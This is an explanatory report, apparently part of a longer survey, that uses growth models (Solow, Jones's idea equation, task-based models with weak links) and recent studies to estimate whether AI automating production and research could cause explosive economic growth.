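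Growth accounting has a related difficulty with labour-saving technology. It usually assumes that 1% more capital always raises output by the same percentage. If machines and workers are poor substitutes, that percentage falls as machines become plentiful, and the method attributes too much growth to capital and too little to technology. Crafts and Woltjer discuss the example of Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between 1960 and 1990. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, TFP growth there would have been about 0.8 percentage points a year higher than the usual method gives.

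Acemoglu's formula fails if AI can do everything. Suppose AI did all the work that people now do, at no cost. With a labour share of 57%, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. But this counts only the savings on work that people already do. With free labour, firms could also expand without the diminishing returns that a fixed workforce causes. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and his formula can't be used to estimate growth in that case.

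## The Solow model with and without human labour as a limit

Unlike Acemoglu's formula, the Solow model can show what would happen if machines supplied as much labour as firms wanted. While human labour remains a limit, even a sudden doubling of productivity causes only a temporary burst of growth in the model. If machines do all the work, fast growth can last, but only if they are cheap. If they are expensive, the economy grows by at most about 3% a year, much as it does now.

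### Saving and the steady state

The model takes the production function Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α) and adds a rule for how capital builds up. Every year people save a fixed share s of output and invest it, while a share δ of the existing capital wears out:

change in K = s·Y − δ·K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

g_K = s·(Y/K) − δ

Here Y/K is the yearly output per unit of capital. If capital grows while the workforce and technology stay the same, diminishing returns lower Y/K, and capital grows more slowly. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital stops growing once it is worth five years of output. The yearly wear then equals 25% of a year's output, so saving only replaces worn-out capital. Economists call this the steady state.

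If technology improves and the population grows, capital and output keep growing but settle at the same rate, as Whelan (2021) shows in *The Solow Model*. Putting g_K = g_Y into the growth accounting formula gives

g_Y = g_A/(1−α) + n

where g_A is TFP growth and n is the growth of the workforce. With a capital share of one third, TFP growth of 1.33% and workforce growth of 1%, output grows by 3% a year and output per head by 2%. Capital settles at s/(δ + g_Y), or about 3.1 years of output.

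The saving rate does not appear in the formula for long-run growth. If people doubled their saving from 25% to 50% of output, capital growth would jump from 3% to 11% and output growth from 3% to 5.7%. Y/K would then fall, gradually bringing output growth back to 3%. Output per head would end up 41% higher than otherwise, which is a level effect. Even saving all output would only double output per head, and would leave nothing to consume.

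The model also predicts that an economy that loses capital will grow quickly until it has rebuilt what it lost. Whelan points to the fast post-war growth of Germany and Japan, and to a study of Vietnam, where by 2002 the most heavily bombed regions showed little lasting damage relative to the others.

### A one-time doubling of productivity

If AI doubled TFP overnight and technology then kept improving at its old rate, output would double immediately. Saving would double too, so capital would grow faster and raise output further. In the long run, both capital and output would be 2^(1/(1−α)) times as high as without AI. With a capital share α of one third, that is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

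The extra growth takes decades to arrive. The doubling halves the ratio of capital to output, and the standard formula for how long it takes to make up half of such a gap, which Dalgaard (2007) derives in *Calculating the Time It Takes to Get Half Way to Steady State* for a version without technology growth, is roughly

ln 2 / ((1−α)·(δ + n + x))

where x is the growth in output per head that comes from technology. With depreciation of 5%, population growth of 1% and technology growth of 2%, the answer is 13 years.

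| Years after the doubling | Output (old path = 1) | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.7% |
| 13 | 2.45 | 3.9% |
| 26 | 2.65 | 3.4% |
| 39 | 2.74 | 3.2% |
| Long run | 2.83 | 3.0% |

A doubling would not happen overnight. If it took ten years, growth would average about 11% a year, including the 3% that would have happened anyway. This would be extraordinary for a rich country but well short of explosive.

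Ten years of growth at 20% would multiply output by 6.2, and ten years at 30% by 13.8. Capital would grow more slowly than output. With saving still at 25%, the capital stock would fall from 3.1 years of output to 1.3 during the decade of 20% growth, so most of the growth would have to come from TFP. TFP would have to rise a little over fourfold in the 20% decade and about eightfold in the 30% one. The deliberately bold version of Acemoglu's formula gave a TFP gain of 22% in ten years. So as long as people remain essential to production, a tenfold rise in growth would require a productivity gain far larger than adding up tasks can produce.

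### When machines do all the work

Solow introduced the model in his 1956 paper, *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, and stated one of its assumptions in a footnote: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." The argument for explosive growth drops that assumption.

Investors can then divide their money between mechanical workers and the equipment they use, so returns to capital no longer diminish. Y/K stays constant, and output grows at the same rate as capital:

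g = s·(Y/K) − δ

This growth continues for ever without any improvement in technology, but it need not be fast. With saving of 25%, capital worth three years of output and depreciation of 5%, growth is 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. To reach 20%, the machines would have to produce output equal to their own value in one year instead of three.

We can translate this into the price of a machine. Capital now earns about a third of income and is worth about three years of output, so it returns about 11% a year before depreciation. If a mechanical worker lasts as long as other capital, a firm will want one when its price falls below nine years' wages, because the wage it saves is then more than 11% of the price. For very fast growth, the price has to fall much further:

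| Price of a machine that replaces one worker | Total capital, in years of output | Growth if 5% of capital wears out each year | Growth if 20% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years' wages | 9 | −2% | −17% |
| 1.7 years' wages | 3 | 3.3% | −12% |
| 4 months' wages | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 9 weeks' wages | 0.67 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| 6 weeks' wages | 0.5 | 45% | 30% |

Negative growth here means that the machines could not sustain the economy without people. Machines might therefore begin to replace workers long before they were cheap enough to cause explosive growth. Durability matters almost as much as price, and computer chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings.

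Capital is worth so many years of output today mainly because of buildings. In 2017, according to *Capital Accumulation*, American homes, offices, factories and public structures were worth about 1.9 years of GDP, while equipment was worth less than a third of a year. An economy made up mostly of chips and robots could plausibly have capital worth less than one year of output, but only if it needed fewer buildings per dollar of output than today's economy does.

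The machines must also be able to make more machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which a robot replaces one worker in ordinary production but only part of a worker in a robot factory. If robot factories still need people, the number of robots eventually reaches a ceiling, and so does output. Growth continues only if the robots in a robot factory can produce more robots than the factory uses. Robots that can do every job except building robots would therefore raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

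### Partial automation and accelerating growth

Machines could also take over some tasks and leave the rest to people. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which α is the share of tasks that machines do. Lasting growth per head is still g_A/(1−α), so automation raises it even if TFP grows no faster. With TFP growth of 1.33% a year:

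| Share of tasks done by machines | Lasting growth per head |
|---|---|
| 33% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 67% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 13.3% |
| 93% | 20% |

Growth speeds up because better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and those machines do a larger share of the work. Most of the rise comes when automation is nearly complete. Increasing the automated share of tasks from a third to two-thirds only doubles the growth rate, while going from 80% to 93% triples it.

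These are long-run rates, and the economy would approach them slowly. If machines took over 90% of tasks, the ratio of capital to output would take about 36 years to get halfway to its new level. Growth in total output would start at only about 4%, leaving aside any immediate gain from the automation itself.

The model's predictions also conflict with the historical record. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so capital's share of income and the growth rate should both have risen, but both were fairly stable in the twentieth-century United States. Aghion and colleagues discuss two possible reasons. People may have invented new tasks as fast as they automated old ones, or the remaining human tasks may have become more valuable because machines are poor substitutes for them.

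Zeira's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If it were above one, capital could replace labour easily enough that growth might continue without better technology, even though no machine was a perfect substitute for a worker. In 1956, Solow worked out a case with an elasticity of two, in which income per head rose without limit if people saved enough and capital was productive enough. However, Trammell and Korinek cite estimates well below one for today's economies, so for this to happen AI would have to change how production works, not just improve existing machines.

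If machines do everything and technology also improves, growth accelerates. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, Y/K equals A, so output grows at the rate g_A + s·A − δ, which rises with A. They call it a "Type I" explosion if the growth rate rises without limit but never becomes infinite.

The acceleration can still be very slow. Suppose that when machines take over the work, capital is worth three years of output, saving is 25% of output and depreciation is 5% a year. If technology improves by 1.33% a year, growth starts at 4.7% and takes almost 80 years to reach 20%. If it improves by 5% a year, growth reaches 20% after about 18 years. Hanson assumed much faster improvement in a 2001 model that Trammell and Korinek summarise, in which the cost of capital halves every two years as computers improve. In that model the economy grows by 4.3% a year while people do the work and by 45% a year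 after machines become cheap enough to replace them.

### Three reasons to expect explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu base their case on three drivers. Only one of them, increasing returns from the feedback between output and ideas that Davidson describes, depends on technology produced by research.

The second is the rapid growth of a digital workforce, which they calculate with much the same model as above. They use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, matching computing power cost about $15,000, or roughly ten weeks of average American pay on their figures. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, total capital would be worth about eight months of output, and a 20% saving rate would be enough for 30% growth.

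The result is sensitive to that price. A higher estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^16 operations a second, would raise the price to $150,000 and cut growth to 6%. If each digital worker also needed a robot costing $100,000, about the price they give for an industrial spot-welding robot, growth would be 7%. They expect the price of hardware to halve about every two and a half years, which would reverse a tenfold rise in cost in just over eight years.

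Depreciation is a bigger problem for the calculation than the paper suggests. The main result leaves it out, but the hardware example assumes that a chip runs for three years, so about a third of the digital workforce would need replacing each year. If all capital wore out at 30% a year, saving of 20% would produce no growth. The paper acknowledges that saving would have to double to 40% to compensate, and points out that some East Asian countries have saved that much, but the whole world would have to do so.

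The third driver is a level effect that arrives quickly. If machines took over 90% of tasks and made their products almost free, people could concentrate on the remaining 10%. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, output would rise a hundredfold. Spread over 17 years, this would mean growth of about 31% a year, though that growth would not last. But a hundredfold rise requires an almost unlimited supply of machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million digital workers, fewer than the American workforce. They consider this driver the weakest of the three.

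### Nine counterarguments

They also rate how likely each of nine proposed obstacles is to block explosive growth. "Unlikely" means a 10–33% chance, and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

| Possible obstacle | Verdict | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to be worldwide and last for decades |
| Other fixed factors | Unlikely | Use of land and energy could grow about a hundredfold |
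| Slow automation | Unlikely | Few estimates imply a delay of more than 40 years |
| Difficulty of making AI do what people intend | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Errors in measuring GDP | Unlikely | Past revisions to GDP show no consistent bias |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | A digital workforce can grow without new technology |
| Preference for human-made goods and services | Very unlikely | Output could still rise about eightfold on pessimistic assumptions |
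| Past technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them turned labour into something investors could buy |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | The economy is still far too small to reach them |

If the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the middle of each obstacle's range. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall verdict is "about as likely as not", or 33–66%, if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. They justify the higher figure by arguing that the obstacles are related, since AI powerful enough to get round one could probably get round others. That is reasonable, but their conclusion then rests partly on a judgement about how useful very capable AI would be, which none of the nine separate verdicts establishes.

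**Regulation.** Their historical example is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated it from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government repealed it. A ban on exports is a poor guide to rules about domestic use, because a country can require a human doctor or judge without help from abroad. The better argument is that the economies with the loosest rules would soon produce most of the world's output. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output grew by 35% a year while the rest grew by 3%. They would make up half the world economy after four years, and world growth would pass 30% after about ten. Regulation would therefore have to cover nearly all large economies to prevent explosive growth, but a few cautious countries could easily miss out on that growth.

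**Land and energy.** The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that models like Erdil and Besiroglu's balance on a knife edge. If returns to capital diminish even slightly, growth eventually fades. This is correct in the long run, but a burst of growth could be over by then. The next table starts with capital worth one year of output, saving of 25% and depreciation of 5%, and adds an input that cannot grow:

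| Exponent of the fixed input | Growth at the start | After output has risen 10-fold | After output has risen 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 7% | 2% |

With an exponent of 0.05, close to land's present share of income, the effect is small, but that share could rise. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. These figures show how far energy and land use could eventually expand, but are little guide to how quickly anyone could build the power stations. A low limit on the speed of construction would prevent explosive growth even if sunlight were plentiful.

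**Slow automation** seems the most serious of the three, because a delay of a few decades would be enough. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, output rises 10,000-fold, which means average growth of 12% a year if the rise takes 80 years and 30% if it takes 35. They regard 30–40 years as the slowest plausible transition, so average growth would only just reach the threshold in that case. If output rose only a hundredfold, a 35-year transition would mean average growth of 14% a year.

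Their best reply is that the gains would come unevenly. If tasks depend on one another, automating the last few removes the final bottlenecks, and growth could pass 30% near the end after decades of being much slower. But growth would only get that fast if machines took over those last tasks, including physical work that may need expensive robots.

### Investment, demand and technology

The Solow model assumes that each dollar saved becomes a dollar of working capital immediately, but companies need years to build chip factories and power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu tested the effect of a delay between saving and investment. If the typical delay is about three years, growth falls to roughly 60% of what it would otherwise be. They consider this small enough to ignore, but it would cut growth from 30% to about 18%, well below their threshold. The price of digital workers could easily double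 if every company tried to buy chips at once, and that would have almost the same effect. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling the best of those rates is plausible with AI's help, though nobody has done it.

The model also assumes that somebody buys everything the economy produces. Solow described his analysis as full-employment economics that set aside problems of weak demand. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that people remain the final consumers, so investors who only built more capital would end up with factories that nobody needed. If the saving rate stayed fixed at 25%, consumption would have to grow as fast as output, which at 20% a year means rising 6.2-fold in ten years.

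People could probably find uses for that much output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would raise GDP by orders of magnitude. It is less certain that people could pay for it. If machines replaced workers, most income would go to the owners of capital, who tend to save a larger share of their income than wage earners do. Higher saving speeds up growth in the model, but in a real economy it could leave too few buyers. Governments could fix this with taxes and transfers. The Foundation treats weak demand as a short-run problem for policymakers, but a ten-year boom is short enough for it to matter.

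The model takes the growth of technology as given. If AI did research as well as production, technology would improve faster as the economy grew, and the growth rates calculated here could be too low.

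## When AI does the research: models in which technology feeds on itself

The Solow model takes technological progress as given, but later models make it depend on how many people are doing research and how hard new ideas have become to find. If AI can do the research, better technology could increase the amount of research being done, which would improve technology faster still. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an "intelligence explosion". In economists' current models, an explosion is possible but far from certain, and depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

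### The idea equation

Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995. In a simple form it is

g_A = c·R/A^β

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology A, R is research effort, c is a constant, and the exponent β measures how strongly returns diminish. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. Kremer's population loop has the same form, with everyone counted as a researcher.

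For technology to grow at a constant rate, research effort has to grow as fast as A^β. So if both grow steadily, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated β at 3.1 for the whole American economy and 0.2 for computer chips.

The figure for chips is low, even though doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, because density doubled more than twenty times over the same period. An eighteenfold rise over about 45 years is growth of roughly 6.5% a year in researchers, compared with 35% a year in density (both continuously compounded), and 6.5/35 is about 0.2. With a fixed number of researchers, a doubling of chip density would slow further progress by only 13%, compared with 88% for a doubling of technology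 in the economy as a whole.

### Why human research leads to steady growth

When people do the research, technology growth settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by β. If technology grew faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than research effort, and growth would slow. With β at 3.1, research effort must grow by 4.1% a year to sustain the TFP growth of 1.33% a year used in the Solow examples.

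Economists call such models semi-endogenous. Research inside the model produces the technology, but the long-run growth rate still depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which is set outside the model. The share of workers who do research can't rise indefinitely. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as the population, at 1% a year, TFP growth would eventually fall to about 0.3% a year and growth in output per head to about 0.5%.

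A one-time boost to research therefore raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose AI increased research effort tenfold overnight, and effort then kept growing by 4.1% a year. TFP growth would also jump tenfold, from 1.33% to 13.3%, but it would fall to 5% after five years, 3.3% after ten and 2.2% after twenty. In the long run, TFP would be about 2.1 times as high as without the boost.

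Aghion and colleagues find much the same when AI takes over a fixed share of research tasks and people must still do the rest. Growth stays higher only if AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The same number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has a similar effect to steadily adding researchers.

If AI does all the research, research effort (R) can rise with technology (A). Suppose that doubling A also doubles the number of digital researchers that the same money can run. Then R is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is below 1, growth speeds up and technology becomes infinite at a finite date, which Aghion and colleagues call a "Type II" explosion. If β is above 1, growth still slows down. By the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, β is below 1 for chip research and above 1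 for the whole economy, so fully automating research would speed up growth in chip technology but would not stop growth from slowing across the economy.

### Four feedback loops

AI could speed up several technologies at once, and each would help the others. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a 2026 working paper that combines these technologies in one model. Korinek, one of the four economists, did this research at the University of Virginia and now works at the Anthropic Institute.

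The model has a digital workforce whose size depends on how much money people have invested in chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how much work the software gets out of that computing. Digital workers can enlarge this workforce in four ways:

- In software research, they make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more digital workers.
- In hardware research, they design better chips, so each dollar buys more computing.
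- In production, they make goods and services, and people invest part of the extra output in chips.
- In general research, they raise TFP in the rest of the economy, which also increases output and investment.

The software and hardware loops are technological and can work without extra spending, while the production loop is economic. General research improves technology, but it enlarges the digital workforce only by making the economy richer.

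Suppose the digital workforce grows by 1%, and AI does a share f of the tasks in hardware research. Research effort on hardware then rises by f%, and in the long run chips improve by f/β%. With β at 0.2, that is 5f%, so the strength of the loop is 5. For software, Davidson's team puts β at about 1, which gives a strength of 1. In general research, 1/β is 0.32, but higher TFP also leads to more investment in ordinary capital, as in the Solow model. Dividing 0.32 by labour's share of income, about 0.65, accounts for this and gives a strength of about 0.5. The production loop has a strength of 1.

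Adding up the four effects gives the further growth in the digital workforce that results from the original 1%. If the total is more than 1%, each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes. The condition is therefore

f_production + f_software + 5·f_hardware + 0.5·f_general > 1

where each f is the share of the work now done by people that AI takes over in that activity.

| Activity | β | Strength of loop | Contribution if AI does 13.3% of tasks |
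|---|---|---|---|
| Production | – | 1 | 0.13 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 | 0.67 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Total | | 7.5 | 1.00 |

If AI took over the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold would be about 13%. If it worked only in software and hardware research, it would need to do 17% of the tasks there. Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the total. Davidson and colleagues write in their summary that automating a hardware task counts about ten times as much as automating one in production, but the 13% threshold fits the working paper's figure of five. A figure of ten would lower the threshold to 8%.

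Below the threshold, the loops raise steady growth without causing an explosion. With the rounded strengths above, and a human workforce and research staff that all grow at the same constant rate, long-run growth changes as follows:

| Share of tasks AI does everywhere | Long-run growth (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 7% | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 12.2% | 10 |
| 13.3% or more | No limit |

Davidson and colleagues put the share needed to double growth at 8% rather than 7%. With either figure, a lasting tenfold rise in growth is possible only in a narrow range just below the threshold. An economy in which AI kept taking over tasks would pass through that range on the way to an explosion, so the model gives little reason to expect growth to settle at ten times its old rate.

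### From the threshold to a date

In one simulation, AI does all software research and a small share of the work elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Fully automating software research brings the total to the threshold of 1, so any automation elsewhere pushes it over. If AI did 5% of the work in the other three activities, the total would be 1.33.

Davidson and colleagues warn that the explosion could still take many decades if the total is only slightly above the threshold of 1. The six-year figure also leaves out tasks that remain slow because only people can do them.

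Even with the software loop alone, the date is sensitive to β. If AI does all software research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and β is below 1, then software efficiency becomes infinite after 1/((1−β)·g) years, where g is its initial growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects estimates of 1/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The last column below assumes that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, roughly as it has in language models.

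| Basis of estimate | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | Infinite after 1.9 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | Infinite after 4.4 years |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | Infinite after 5.5 years |
| Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | Infinite after 14 years |
| Break-even | 1 | Keeps tripling every year |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | Slows to 40% a year after ten years |

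Every estimate in the table except the one for language models has an uncertainty range that includes 1. Existing data therefore cannot rule out that software research would feed on itself, or that it would gradually slow down. The figures also assume that AI researchers start at the old pace. If they progressed three times as fast from the first day, each date would arrive in a third of the time, but a β above 1 would still prevent an explosion.

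Davidson and colleagues take their estimates of the returns to research from Bloom's team and from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The lowest software estimate in the table comes from chess programs. Progress in chess is easy to measure because anyone can run an old program and a new one on the same computer and count the wins. But chess has fixed rules and an immediate test of success, which language models lack. The 13% threshold barely depends on which software estimate is right, since it would be 13.6% with the chess figure and 11.9% with the one for language models. It depends far more on hardware. If chip makers came close to physical limits and the strength of the hardware loop fell from 5 to 1, the threshold would rise to 29%. Better chips also take years to design and manufacture, so even a strong hardware loop could be slow.

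### Capability and efficiency

The 13% threshold also assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of one, so enough digital labour on a few tasks can make up for any shortage of people on the others. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, instead uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks. At that value, even unlimited digital labour on 13% of the tasks would raise research output by only 43%. For progress to keep speeding up, AI must go on taking over new tasks. Davidson's team likewise finds that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks.

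Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total supply of digital labour. With a fixed number of chips and people, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

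The test for efficiency is almost the same as before, and any ratio of efficiency growth to research staff growth above 1 passes. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it in half of its attempts. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task below some length and none above it, and uses the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is spread between short and long tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needs people, which gives a score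 of 3.45, well above the pass mark of 1.

That score is uncertain because METR chose the 96 tasks to test AI systems rather than to represent the work of a research laboratory. Some long projects may also be hard for reasons other than length, such as having no clear test of success. Tadepalli allows for some of this uncertainty with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. The ranges are partly a matter of judgement, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which is a more robust result. Estimates of its growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular improvements. The researchers accounted for a total efficiency gain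 of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the amount of computing used. If most software improvements help only with more computing, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips is unlikely.

The fixed stock could also limit research by slowing the experiments AI researchers need to test their ideas. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A million digital researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out, which makes an explosion look easier than it would be if they were a bottleneck.

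### What AI-run research showed in 2026

By mid-2026, AI was doing a substantial amount of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the leading companies. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

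Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, to judge whether this is enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so doubling effort roughly doubles efficiency. Software has to become about 2.7 times as efficient to raise the index by 6.5 points. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% for effort to keep pace.

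They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback was too weak even on the survey answers, which were probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be only 4% per point.

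But both figures in this comparison could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency is rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. The 9% is also an average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17% a point, already above the 15% threshold. The paper concludes that the feedback is probably getting stronger, and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

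This evidence is of little use for estimating β, because lines of code, computing budgets and productivity surveys measure research effort, while β depends on how much progress that effort produces. Companies could report the same AI agent activity under very different values of β. If effort grew tenfold a year and software efficiency still only tripled, β would be about 2.1 and the loop would be weak. If efficiency also grew tenfold, β would be 1.

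β determines how quickly the gain from extra research effort fades, so we could not infer it at first from even a clear acceleration in progress. In the idea equation, doubling effort immediately doubles the growth rate of technology, whatever β is. Suppose software efficiency is tripling each year, effort is growing just fast enough to sustain that, and a one-time doubling of effort then doubles the growth rate. After a year, about 80% of the extra growth is gone if β is 1, but only about a third if β is 0.2. Software changes so quickly that we could learn a lot about β from a year or two of good data on both effort and efficiency, but the companies do not publish such data.

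Past estimates of β may also be a poor guide because they are based on human researchers. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that people need ever more years of study to reach the frontier of their field, which might not hold back an AI that can absorb far more knowledge. The other is that researchers may have already found the easy ideas, in which case AI would face the same problem, even if it is better at research.

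AI might also speed up only certain kinds of research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing. If AI cut the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of temporary spurt is likely, especially where results are easy to check. AI systems had already beaten people on some optimisation problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but still often failed at complex debugging.

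### From better AI to faster economic growth

An explosion in AI software progress would not necessarily cause an explosion in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. For example, AI could get much better at writing training code without getting much better at running a hospital.

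The largest economic effect might come through research in fields other than AI. If AI did all of that research, a digital workforce growing by about 43% a year would eventually make output grow by about 20% a year, even if people still did all the ordinary production. But AI would also have to do the clinical trials, field tests and laboratory work, much of which takes physical equipment and a lot of time.

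If AI did only 5% of the work in production, a tenfold larger digital workforce would raise output by about 8% at first, and by 12% once firms had added other capital to match. Repeated every year, this would still be very fast growth, but it assumes that more digital labour on those few tasks can keep making up for scarce labour on the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.61, even an unlimited digital workforce would raise the economy's effective supply of labour by only about 14%, and growth would then depend on how quickly AI took over other tasks.

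## How slow tasks limit growth: evidence from past automation and simulations

People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. As Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), somebody still has to decide which calculation to run or which hypothesis to test. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly a weak link, because it limits total output however fast other tasks improve. Similarly, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, and better engines would not have prevented the explosion.

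Simulations that include weak links give very different results. In one, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, while in another, world growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links. But the simulations also differ greatly in how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and this affects their results more.

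### An economy with ten tasks

The basic Solow formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, so a large enough supply of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Models with weak links use an elasticity σ below one. Output is then

Y = (w₁·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + wₙ·Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to one. With ten equally weighted tasks and σ = 0.5, this simplifies to

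Y = 10 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over the ten tasks, and each worker produces one unit. Each task then has an output of 10, and so does the whole economy. If machines then do nine of the tasks for free and without limit, nine of the terms in the denominator fall to zero, leaving 10/(1/10), or 100. Output has risen tenfold, although the ten people on the last task work no faster than before and the other 90 have nothing to do. If those 90 join the last task, its output rises to 100 and the economy's to 1,000, a hundredfold increase from the start.

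The next table converts these gains into average growth rates, and adds the results for a lower elasticity:

| σ | Displaced workers | Rise in output | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | Growth per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stay in old tasks | 10-fold | 26% | 8% |
| 0.5 | Move to the last task | 100-fold | 58% | 17% |
| 0.3 | Stay in old tasks | 2.7-fold | 10% | 3% |
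| 0.3 | Move to the last task | 27-fold | 39% | 12% |

A slow task therefore limits output, but the economy can still grow explosively before reaching that limit. Afterwards, output grows only as fast as people get better at the last unautomated task. The limit prevents explosive growth only if it is low or if the economy approaches it slowly.

Even if the machines produced only 100 times the old quantity of the nine tasks, rather than an unlimited amount, output would rise 9.2-fold if workers stayed in their old tasks and 53-fold if they all moved to the last one.

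### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up a larger share. Farming is the clearest case. Its products became so cheap that people now spend a small part of their income on them, and most spending goes to other things, including services that are hard to speed up.

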